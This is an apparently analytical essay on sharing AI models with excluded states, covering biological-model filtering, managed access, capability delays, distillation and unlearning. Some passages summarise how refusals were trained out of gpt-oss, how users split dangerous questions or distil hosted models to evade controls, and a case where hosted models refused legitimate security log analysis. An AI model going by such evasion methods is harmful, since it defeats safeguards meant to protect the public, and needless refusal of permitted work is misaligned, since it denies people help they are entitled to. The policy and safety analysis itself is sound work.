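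The work also no longer requires a specialist. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that an AI engineer with no biology background used a coding agent to repeat much of Black and colleagues' result in a weekend. They think the actual risk from Evo 2 remains low, however, because other public models do better.

No unfiltered version of Evo 2 exists, so neither Black nor Wei could compare the two. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without, at five sizes up to three billion parameters. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. It had more effect in larger models. As model size increased,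 filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much at predicting non-viral ones.

Yet fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle in much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues caution that they measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

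These results complicate the premise that a narrow model's limits last. Unlike a weather model, a filtered biological model is missing an ability that someone could restore. It already has most of what it needs to learn about viruses, and the data are largely public. A ministry could easily afford the eighty dollars, and so could a vaccine institute, which matters because Black and colleagues warn that filtering may hold back vaccine design.

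### How many biological tools have safeguards

Most biological models have even less protection. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard. The share was 95% among frontier language models but 1.4% among the other biological models. Developers had documented a pre-release risk assessment for 2.5% of all the models. Because many biological models are harmless, a low overall figure is not alarming in itself, and the figures for the dangerous models matter more.

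RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes how the research institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading tools. They rated 13 "red", meaning high concern, and 15 "amber", meaning they need a closer look. Several of the red tools have capabilities such as predicting which mutations may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, adds that more than 60% of the tools in the highest category are open source, and that the 57 tools come from 24 countries.

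An excluded state can therefore already get many of the narrow models that a cautious provider would withhold. Zakaria also points out that developers can build many such tools with modest computing power, so export controls on chips do little to prevent this. Refusing to share still has some effect when a provider's model is better than the public tools, particularly if the provider trained it on unpublished experiments.

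Many of these tools are hard to operate, so a lack of skill used to be a further barrier. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers found that agents built on general language models can carry out the first steps of using such tools. A provider therefore has to assess a narrow model together with the general models that the recipient can download to operate it.

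### Managed access when the user is a state

The usual proposal for tools not yet released is managed access, in which developers check who wants a model before allowing its use. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out four levels of risk. At each level above the lowest, it sets stricter requirements for downloading a model than for using it through an API.

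| Risk | Example | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Broad model of proteins or genomes, not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
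| High | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Some commercial precedent already exists. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

Such checks work less well between governments. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes relying on research institutions, which already vet their staff and review their experiments. That makes sense if the worry is a lone scientist with bad intentions, but if it is the state itself, its government may fund the institution, appoint its director and write the letter confirming that the project is legitimate. Carter and Butchello also say that tests of legitimacy tend to favour well-known, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones,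 particularly in the Global South. An honest laboratory in an excluded state could therefore fail a check that a well-prepared weapons programme would pass.

Another approach is to control the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels. Most data would stay entirely open. The top level covers data that could teach a model how variants of potential pandemic viruses become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known strains. For especially sensitive data, approved researchers would bring their code to a secure facility and could take out only results that the facility had checked.

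Maiwald and colleagues offer some support for this approach. When they filtered out only some viral families, performance fell mostly on those families, so a model does not easily infer the missing data from what remains. But Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only newly created data, and a state with its own high-security laboratory can create more. Data controls would slow such a state, perhaps by years, but would do little to stop a determined one.

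### Models meant only for defence

Some proposals try to avoid the problem by choosing models that favour defence. A technology is defence-dominant if it helps people protect themselves more than it helps others attack them. One of these, the proposal to the US government that listed nine choices about sharing, suggests offering rival states narrow defence-dominant models in return for credible promises to stop certain high-risk AI development. Its examples of defensive technology include early-warning systems, better protection against biological weapons and missiles, help with cybersecurity, and disaster prediction.

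Disaster prediction models carry little risk, since a flood forecast is of little use to an attacker. Many other defensive models are less clearly safe, because attackers benefit from studying defences. For example, companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and Microsoft tested whether AI-designed sequences could get past this screening. The work was defensive and exposed weaknesses that the companies needed to know about. But Carter and Butchello report that the team restricted access to some of the resulting tools and data, which it judged to be dual-use because they could help someone probe or bypass the screening.

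Finding software vulnerabilities is the hardest case. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never intended. A model that finds one reports where the mistake is and what triggers it, which a defender needs to know to fix it and an attacker needs to know to exploit it. No choice of training data can make the model help only defenders find vulnerabilities, because attackers find them in the same way.

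Whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a model that finds software flaws depends on whether the software is already in use. A software company can search its own code before release and fix the flaws it finds before attackers can exploit them. After release, the defender has to write a fix, test it and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been updated. An excluded state is often in this weaker position. Much of the software in its ministries comes from foreign companies, so it can find a flaw but may have to wait for someone else to fix it. Until then, the flaw remains wherever the program runs, including in the model provider's own country, and the state can report it or keep it secret for later use.

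A provider could help defenders more than attackers by keeping the model and sharing repairs for the flaws it finds. It could also offer hosted access that searches for flaws only in programs the recipient is responsible for. Both arrangements require the provider to keep the weights. Either might do a lot of good, though the second would require a government to show a foreign company its code, such as the software that runs its tax system.

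Biology has the same problem. A model that predicts how a virus will evade immunity can help scientists update a vaccine before the new variant arrives, or help someone make the variant. Software companies can sometimes release a fix within days, but a new vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured. This delay makes it harder to call such a model defence-dominant, even though vaccine designers have good reason to want it.

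### Ranking domains by hazard

A provider deciding what to share needs some ordering of domains. One useful distinction comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), which concentrates on tools that help to design or optimise something and gives less attention to many that only classify or interpret. It also matters how much work lies between a model's output and actual harm, and how bad that harm could be. On these grounds a reasonable order, from least to most hazardous, would be:

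1. Weather forecasting. The output describes something that nobody can do much to change, and armed forces already have good forecasts.
2. X-ray reading. The model sorts images into diagnoses. A mistake can hurt a patient, but a correct answer gives nobody a weapon.
3. Crop-disease recognition. Naming a disease from a photograph is about as safe as reading an X-ray. It ranks slightly higher because detailed records of where crops are vulnerable could help someone attack a harvest, and a model that predicted how to make a plant disease spread would belong near the top.
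4. Predicting protein structures and interactions. These models describe molecules rather than design them, but designers use their predictions.
5. Drug design. The 2022 demonstration showed that a search for safe molecules can become a search for toxic ones. Somebody still has to make the molecule, and known poisons already exist.
6. Protein design. These models can produce working molecules unlike any in nature, including, potentially, new toxins that screening might not recognise.
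7. Broad genome models, even filtered ones. Carter and Butchello would rate many of these as low risk if nobody has validated them by experiment. They rank higher here because a state can run the experiments itself and put back the missing data.
8. Vulnerability finding. An attacker needs no laboratory, can act on the output quickly, and can use it against the provider.
9. Models of how pathogens spread, cause disease or evade immunity. Using one for harm takes a laboratory, which a state may well have, and nobody can confine a pandemic to its intended victims.

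Most of the scientific value of these models is in the middle of the list and above. Protein engineering and the design of small molecules, which include most drugs, account for nearly half of the models in Epoch AI's survey. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that researchers have used RFdiffusion to design proteins that bind their targets about as strongly as antibodies used as medicines. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the biological tools and datasets that RAND wants to protect also contribute to some of today's most exciting medical advances. A provider could share models from the first four places with little worry, but a drug company or vaccine institute in an excluded state would mostly ask for the others.

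## Smaller, older and distilled models: limiting the level of ability

A provider that would rather not rank domains by hazard can share a general model and limit its overall ability. The recipient then gets a single system that can draft letters, write software and answer a clinician's question about any complaint, which no set of narrow models can offer, though it does all of this less well than a frontier model. The provider hopes that causing serious harm takes more ability than everyday work does. To limit the model's ability, the provider can train a smaller model or share an older one.

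### How distillation works

The usual way to make a small model good for its size is distillation, in which a strong model (the teacher) helps train a weaker one (the student). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the standard method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "fever and a stiff", a good model might give "neck" a probability of 0.90, "back" 0.08 and "shoulder" 0.02. Ordinary training uses only the word that came next in the source text, here "neck", while distillation uses all three probabilities, so the student model also learns that "back" is a more sensible continuation than "shoulder".

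The developer runs the same text through both models and compares the teacher's probability for each token, *p<sub>i</sub>*, with the student's, *q<sub>i</sub>*. The student's error, or loss, is

*L* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log *q<sub>i</sub>*

If the student assigns the three words probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the loss is about 0.60. The loss reaches its minimum, about 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss.

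Hinton and colleagues also soften the probabilities so that the unlikely words count for more. They divide each of the teacher's scores, *z<sub>i</sub>*, by a number *T*, called the temperature, before converting them:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The student uses the same temperature during training, and developers often add a second loss term based on the word that actually came next in the text.

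This method requires the teacher's probabilities, which the user of a hosted model normally can't see. But the user can collect the teacher's answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. The teacher picks each token with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, so over enough samples the average loss comes to the same sum as before. Distillation therefore works with text alone, though it needs more text than it would with the probabilities.

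In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made six smaller versions of its reasoning model R1 by training them on text that R1 had generated. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while a version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. On graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, the three models scored 71.5%, 62.1% and 33.8%, so the smallest did only somewhat better than guessing.

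A small student model has fewer weights for storing facts, and it learns little about subjects the teacher's answers did not cover. It can also seem better than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that the students had copied its style much more than its factual accuracy. A clinic using such a model might get confident, well-written advice that gives the wrong dose.

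### Why an older model is different

A provider that shares an older generation does not have to train anything. The model is a former frontier system at full size, and the provider and its customers have had months to discover what it can do. A distilled model is new, so the provider has to test it from the beginning, and small size is no guarantee of low ability. A student of this year's best model may beat last year's best model at some tasks. (Developers also use distillation to make unlearning last, which is a separate purpose.)

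A model's size also determines who can use it. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller version runs in 16 gigabytes. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its downloadable Kimi K3. A health ministry without a data centre might prefer a small distilled model to a large older one.

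### A fixed delay is not a fixed level

The simplest rule for sharing older models is a fixed delay, such as always giving the recipient the models that were at the frontier twelve months ago. The faster frontier models improve, the further behind this leaves the recipient.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where the length is how long a skilled human would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If horizons double every *D* months, a model that is *d* months behind has this horizon:

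delayed horizon = frontier horizon × 2<sup>−*d*/*D*</sup>

For a delay of 12 months and a doubling time of 3.6, the frontier's horizon is 2<sup>3.33</sup>, or about ten, times as long. The delayed model can therefore do tasks of about 2.7 hours, a morning's work, while the frontier model can do more than three working days' worth. If the trend continues, the two will develop like this:

| Date | Frontier | Twelve months behind |
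|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 2.7 hours |
| November 2027 | 270 hours | 27 hours |
| November 2028 | 2,700 hours | 270 hours |

The recipient's horizon is always a tenth of the frontier's, but it also grows tenfold every year. If danger begins at an absolute level, say 100 hours for illustration, the frontier would reach it in about seven months and the recipient in about nineteen. The delay only postpones the danger by a year.

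A provider that wants a fixed level of safety has to refuse to share any model above a set capability threshold, however old the model is. Once the frontier has passed that threshold, the recipient falls another month behind it every month. The offer becomes steadily less attractive, especially compared with the models the recipient can download for free.

The rule fixes the one-year postponement, but the ratio of ten depends on the trend, which has already changed. METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months. At that rate, a model a year behind would have had about three-tenths of the frontier's horizon.

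Progress may speed up further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR report on Anthropic. That report estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a year-old model would have only a hundredth of the frontier's horizon, and everyone would reach any given level of ability sooner.

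Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate both how capable AI models are and how fast they are improving. Naam compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI for real work. The extrapolations imply that by September 2026 the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. OpenAI's internal figure is 133 times smaller, or about twelve minutes, and it grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If Naam is right about the pace, a year-old model has more than a tenth of the best model's ability, and both will take longer to reach a dangerous level.

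The measurements are also uncertain. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to include the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A 10% change in the doubling time would put the ratio of the two horizons at about 8 to 13, so the comparison with the frontier is more reliable than either horizon in hours.

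Equal ratios between time horizons can also represent unequal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The tenfold gap between 2.7 and 27 hours probably represents a large difference in ability, though it was measured mostly on software. Nobody has shown at what horizon, if any, a model becomes dangerous in biology.

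### What a recipient can add to the weights

These horizons apply to models as their developers release them. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, connect it to tools such as a web browser, or spend more computing on each answer. OpenAI tested how much such changes could achieve before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how its researchers trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it.

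The researchers imagined an adversary with skilled engineers, good training software, data on harmful subjects and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Many excluded states would fit this description. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. To improve its ability in biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert material, including laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cyberattack, they gave it access to a computer terminal and trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

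They mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below "High" risk. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared gpt-oss with three downloadable Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on all the others. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was generally the strongest downloadable model in biology, though usually by a small margin. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test. No model, including o3, could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

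According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, which can make up for facts that a small model lacks. In hacking, browsing produced helpful information only 4% of the time. Extra computing did little in either field. Having many copies answer a biology question and taking the most common answer brought no improvement. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. They point out that this many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live system.

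This is fairly good news for limiting a model's level of ability. Removing refusals took little effort, but even OpenAI's engineers could not turn a middling model into a frontier one by training it further on dangerous subjects. Most of the model's hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, and training on a few hundred puzzles did not fix them.

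The study is a careful assessment of one model at one time, but it does not put an upper bound on what a state could do. Its training dataset was small, its tools were basic, and it did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. It probably also underestimated the Chinese models, because it did not retrain them.

Open models have since moved well past gpt-oss. Commey cites July 2026 findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that, on cyber tasks, the leading downloadable models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that in 2024 Epoch AI put the general lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By AISI's figures, the best open models of July 2026 were level with closed models from about December 2025 to March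 2026, at least eight months newer than o3.

OpenAI had already treated its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025. If downloadable models trail hosted ones in biology by about as much as they do in cybersecurity, they have passed that level too.

Some of these models are also very cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. A recipient with the weaker model could therefore make up some of the difference in ability by trying about 70 times for the price of one attempt with the stronger model.

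Wallace and colleagues warn about judging each release only against what is already public. Each model in a series could add almost nothing to the existing risk, yet the total could still climb to a dangerous level. A yearly handover of older models would risk the same mistake, because each one would look harmless compared with the free models available at the time.

### Distillation from a stronger hosted model

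A recipient with internet access to a frontier model can also improve its weaker model by asking the frontier model large numbers of questions and training the weaker model on the answers, whether or not the provider agrees.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

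Sources disagree about how much distillation achieves. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who says Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In July talks, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

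The practical danger for a provider is combining two offers that each look safe. A state with an older model's weights and a frontier subscription for its civil service could train the older model on the frontier model's outputs. If this distillation let it make up six of the twelve months, the formula above gives its model a horizon of about 8.5 hours instead of 2.7.

The provider keeps a host's usual controls over the teacher model and can refuse dangerous questions, so the student learns mostly general skills rather than, for example, how to grow a pathogen. But users can split a dangerous question into parts that look harmless, and they can buy access through intermediaries. A government with thousands of honest users could also hide its collection of training text in their ordinary traffic.

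### Whether anyone uses the delay

Defenders of a delay can accept all of this and still argue that a year is useful. During that year, software companies can use the frontier model to find and repair flaws, and health agencies can prepare for new biological threats. These defenses can raise the level of ability a model needs to be dangerous, so by the time the older model reaches other states, an attack that would once have worked may fail.

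Commey's paper examines this reply with a mathematical model of withholding. The two main groups in the model, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders, each look for a substitute for the withheld AI. They can build, steal or distill one, or wait for a foreign release. Each group succeeds at a random time, at a constant rate of *λ<sub>S</sub>* a year for adversaries and *λ<sub>D</sub>* for defenders, so their average waits are 1/*λ<sub>S</sub>* and 1/*λ<sub>D</sub>* years.

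A provider can also give the AI to selected defenders first and release it to everyone after *τ* years. If those defenders put protection in place at a rate of *μ* a year, the chance that they finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before the general release is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ<sub>S</sub>*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ<sub>S</sub>*)*τ*</sup>)

For a one-year delay, this gives very different answers depending on the speed of each side:

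| Average time to deploy a defence | Average time for adversaries to find a substitute | Chance that the defence comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 70% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 11% |
| 3 years | 13 months | 19% |

The top row uses Commey's illustrative baseline, and the middle row is one of his examples. The bottom row might describe a defence that needs clinical trials and factories. Even delaying general release indefinitely would raise the chance only to 26%, because adversaries would usually find a substitute first.

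Withholding an AI can also give adversaries more time with the capability than defenders. Commey shows that this happens exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster, that is, when *λ<sub>S</sub>* is greater than *λ<sub>D</sub>*. In the baseline, adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. But if defenders find substitutes much faster, releasing the AI mostly helps adversaries.

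An excluded state's intelligence service can steal weights or buy access under false names, while its hospitals and water companies cannot. A delay aimed at the whole state may therefore most affect the people in it who had no hostile purpose.

A weaker model that a defender controls can sometimes be more useful than a stronger one that refuses the task. Commey describes a real case from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with hosted frontier models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model that they ran on their own machines.

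None of this shows that release is always better. Commey compares four policies: permanent control, early access for defenders followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost none. Under the baseline assumptions, early access for defenders does best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards comes first in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is best. The share for permanent control varies from 7.7% to 32.3% depending on how wide a range Commey allows for the assumptions, and nobody has measured most of the quantities they describe.

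The model also concerns public release. Unless the weights leaked, a transfer to one government would give far fewer casual criminals access to the AI. This removes one of the main arguments for control, but not the worry about the government itself.

Commey recommends tying early access to results, such as tested repairs and protected systems, rather than a date. A provider that shares older models could do the same, but it would have to include the recipient's hospitals and power companies among the systems to protect. If only the frontier states repair their software during the delay, the excluded state remains exposed to anyone who first finds a substitute for the withheld model.

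## Removing dangerous knowledge from a general model

A provider could share a strong, recent model that lacks only the dangerous knowledge, instead of an old or small one. The recipient would not have to settle for a model a year behind the frontier, and could still use it for almost any subject. The value of this approach depends largely on how much harmless knowledge is lost along with the dangerous knowledge.

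Researchers need a way to test for dangerous knowledge without publishing it. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry for over $200,000. The questions cover material close to the real hazard, such as laboratory methods that a weapon-maker would have to know first. Random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. For their own tests, they therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

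### Altering a finished model

Most later work compares itself with an unlearning method from Li and colleagues, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. RMU scrambles these numbers when the model reads about the dangerous subject and leaves them alone otherwise. The developer needs a "forget set" of documents on the subject, a "retain set" of harmless ones, and a frozen copy of the original model. Fine-tuning then minimises a loss with two parts:

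*L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub> + *α* *L*<sub>retain</sub>

*L*<sub>forget</sub> = average of ‖*h*(*x*) − *c·u*‖² over texts *x* in the forget set

*L*<sub>retain</sub> = average of ‖*h*(*y*) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)‖² over texts *y* in the retain set

*h* stands for the activations at one middle layer of the model in training, and *h*<sub>0</sub> for those of the frozen copy. The vector *u* points in a random direction, and *c* sets its length. The forget loss is small only when every dangerous passage produces nearly the same meaningless activations, so that the later layers receive no useful information. The retain loss is small when harmless text produces the same activations as in the frozen copy. The number *α* sets the balance between the two losses.

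Li and colleagues first described a version called CUT, which computes a direction instead of drawing one at random. It takes the model's activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism", subtracts those for "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and pushes the model in the resulting direction. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, CUT lowered the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

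Despite the small average loss, scores fell sharply on introductory virology and computer security, which are close to the target. Scores on college biology and college computer science held up. The choice of harmless text partly explains the sharp losses. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers for the retain set, but the method worked better with general Wikipedia text, because papers too close to the target retaught the model the removed material. The training therefore did not reward the model for keeping ordinary virology. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

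Newer methods do somewhat better than RMU. The one in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lowers both hazard scores further and keeps slightly more general knowledge.

Unlearning of this kind changes the model's outputs more than the knowledge stored in its weights, so a little fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second step, distilling the unlearned model into a new network that starts from random weights. Little of the dangerous knowledge reaches the new network because the unlearned model no longer shows it in its outputs.

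Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

*θ*<sub>damaged</sub> = (1 − *α*) *θ*<sub>unlearned</sub> + *αβN*

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *N* is random noise and *β* is the strength of the noise. The parameter *α* (unrelated to the *α* in RMU) ranges from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which erases the old weights. Lee and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma-2-2B with *α* at 0.25 and *β* at 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. They then distilled the undamaged teacher into the weakened model to restore general ability.

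The repaired Gemma scored 4.88% lower on MMLU. Longer distillation might have helped, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training corpus. But it is unlikely to restore related knowledge that was lost. If the unlearning destroyed the teacher's knowledge of harmless virology, the student can't learn it from the teacher's outputs.

### Keeping the material out of training

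The hard part of data filtering is sorting the training data, which can run to hundreds of millions of documents.

O'Brien and colleagues sorted their training documents in two stages. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 papers on the dangerous subjects, and a simple program searched every document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then estimated whether each remaining document concerned the dangerous subjects or harmless biology.

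They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights. For one, they used only the keyword search and dropped every document it flagged, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. For another, they also used the classifier in the final phase, which removed only 5% of that phase's documents. They replaced these with documents that the search had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

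*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' filter caught 98% of the target documents (its recall), but that only 44% of the documents it caught were on target (its precision). More than half of what it caught was therefore harmless, and much of that was presumably biology or medicine. A developer who mostly fears missing a dangerous document may accept this, as O'Brien and colleagues deliberately did. They expect better classifiers to catch fewer harmless documents.

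The study found that removing dangerous knowledge had only minor effects on general ability. It tested the model's knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college exam questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the dangerous material. A health ministry would especially want to know how well the model handles those two subjects.

Filtering whole documents is also imprecise. An article about growing vegetables in water may mention salmonella once, and the filter must keep or discard the entire article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) instead tests two ways of filtering single tokens. With loss masking, the model still sees the unwanted token as context, but training never rewards it for predicting that token. With removal, a blank marker replaces the token, which withholds more information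 but leaves gaps in the sentences.

The classifier has to judge each token by the words on both sides of it, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford built a fairly small classifier, with 224 million weights, and trained it on labels derived from the internal features of a larger model.

The language models tested had up to 1.8 billion weights and were too small to show truly dangerous abilities, so medical knowledge was removed as a stand-in, with biology as the related subject to preserve. Filtering out individual tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as filtering out whole documents, while preserving more knowledge of biology. In the largest models, scores on two medical exams fell to about chance. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects did not fall.

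The effect also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, a developer using unfiltered data would have needed only one seven-thousandth of the computing to match, in medicine, the model trained with tokens removed. The figure for document filtering was about one-thirtieth.

### Acting on the weights during training

Sorting always makes mistakes, and Shilov and colleagues designed their method to tolerate them. They reserve a few weights for the unwanted subject and delete them at the end. In their main experiment they trained a model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. In each block of layers they set aside one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. They then handled three kinds of text differently:

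- Biology articles update only the reserved weights.
- A sample of other articles runs through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- The remaining text updates everything, as in ordinary training.

If the sorting misses a biology article, the model still stores most of what it learns from the article in the reserved weights, because they already respond most strongly to biology. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a separate experiment with Spanish as the unwanted subject. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from about 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

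In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology while keeping the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment. They compared their method with a filter that dropped only biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped articles on the neighbouring subjects. Their model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and better on the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. However, it had only 254 million weights, and they measured how well it predicted text, not what it could do.

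Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, train the model against the unwanted subject, which is again medicine. They first filter out the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they take one step on the most medical of the removed documents. This extra step, called gradient ascent, makes the next token of the text less probable, whereas an ordinary step makes it more probable. The ordinary steps maintain the model's other abilities.

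Training software uses running averages of its past adjustments to calculate the next one, and selectivity depended heavily on how these averages were kept. Glarou and Jaggi keep separate averages for ordinary steps and for suppression. When they used the same averages for both in a small model, suppression raised the error on biology texts by 25.6 instead of 0.57.

### What the provider pays

| Method | Main extra cost |
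|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | Short fine-tuning of a few layers |
| Unlearning, then distilling | 60–80% of the computing for a full retraining, in small-scale tests |
| Filtering documents | Sorting takes under 1% of training compute |
| Filtering tokens | Sorting takes a small fraction of training compute |
| Reserved weights | 5–6% more computing for the same general ability |
| Suppression during training | About 2% more computing, and a third to a half more memory |

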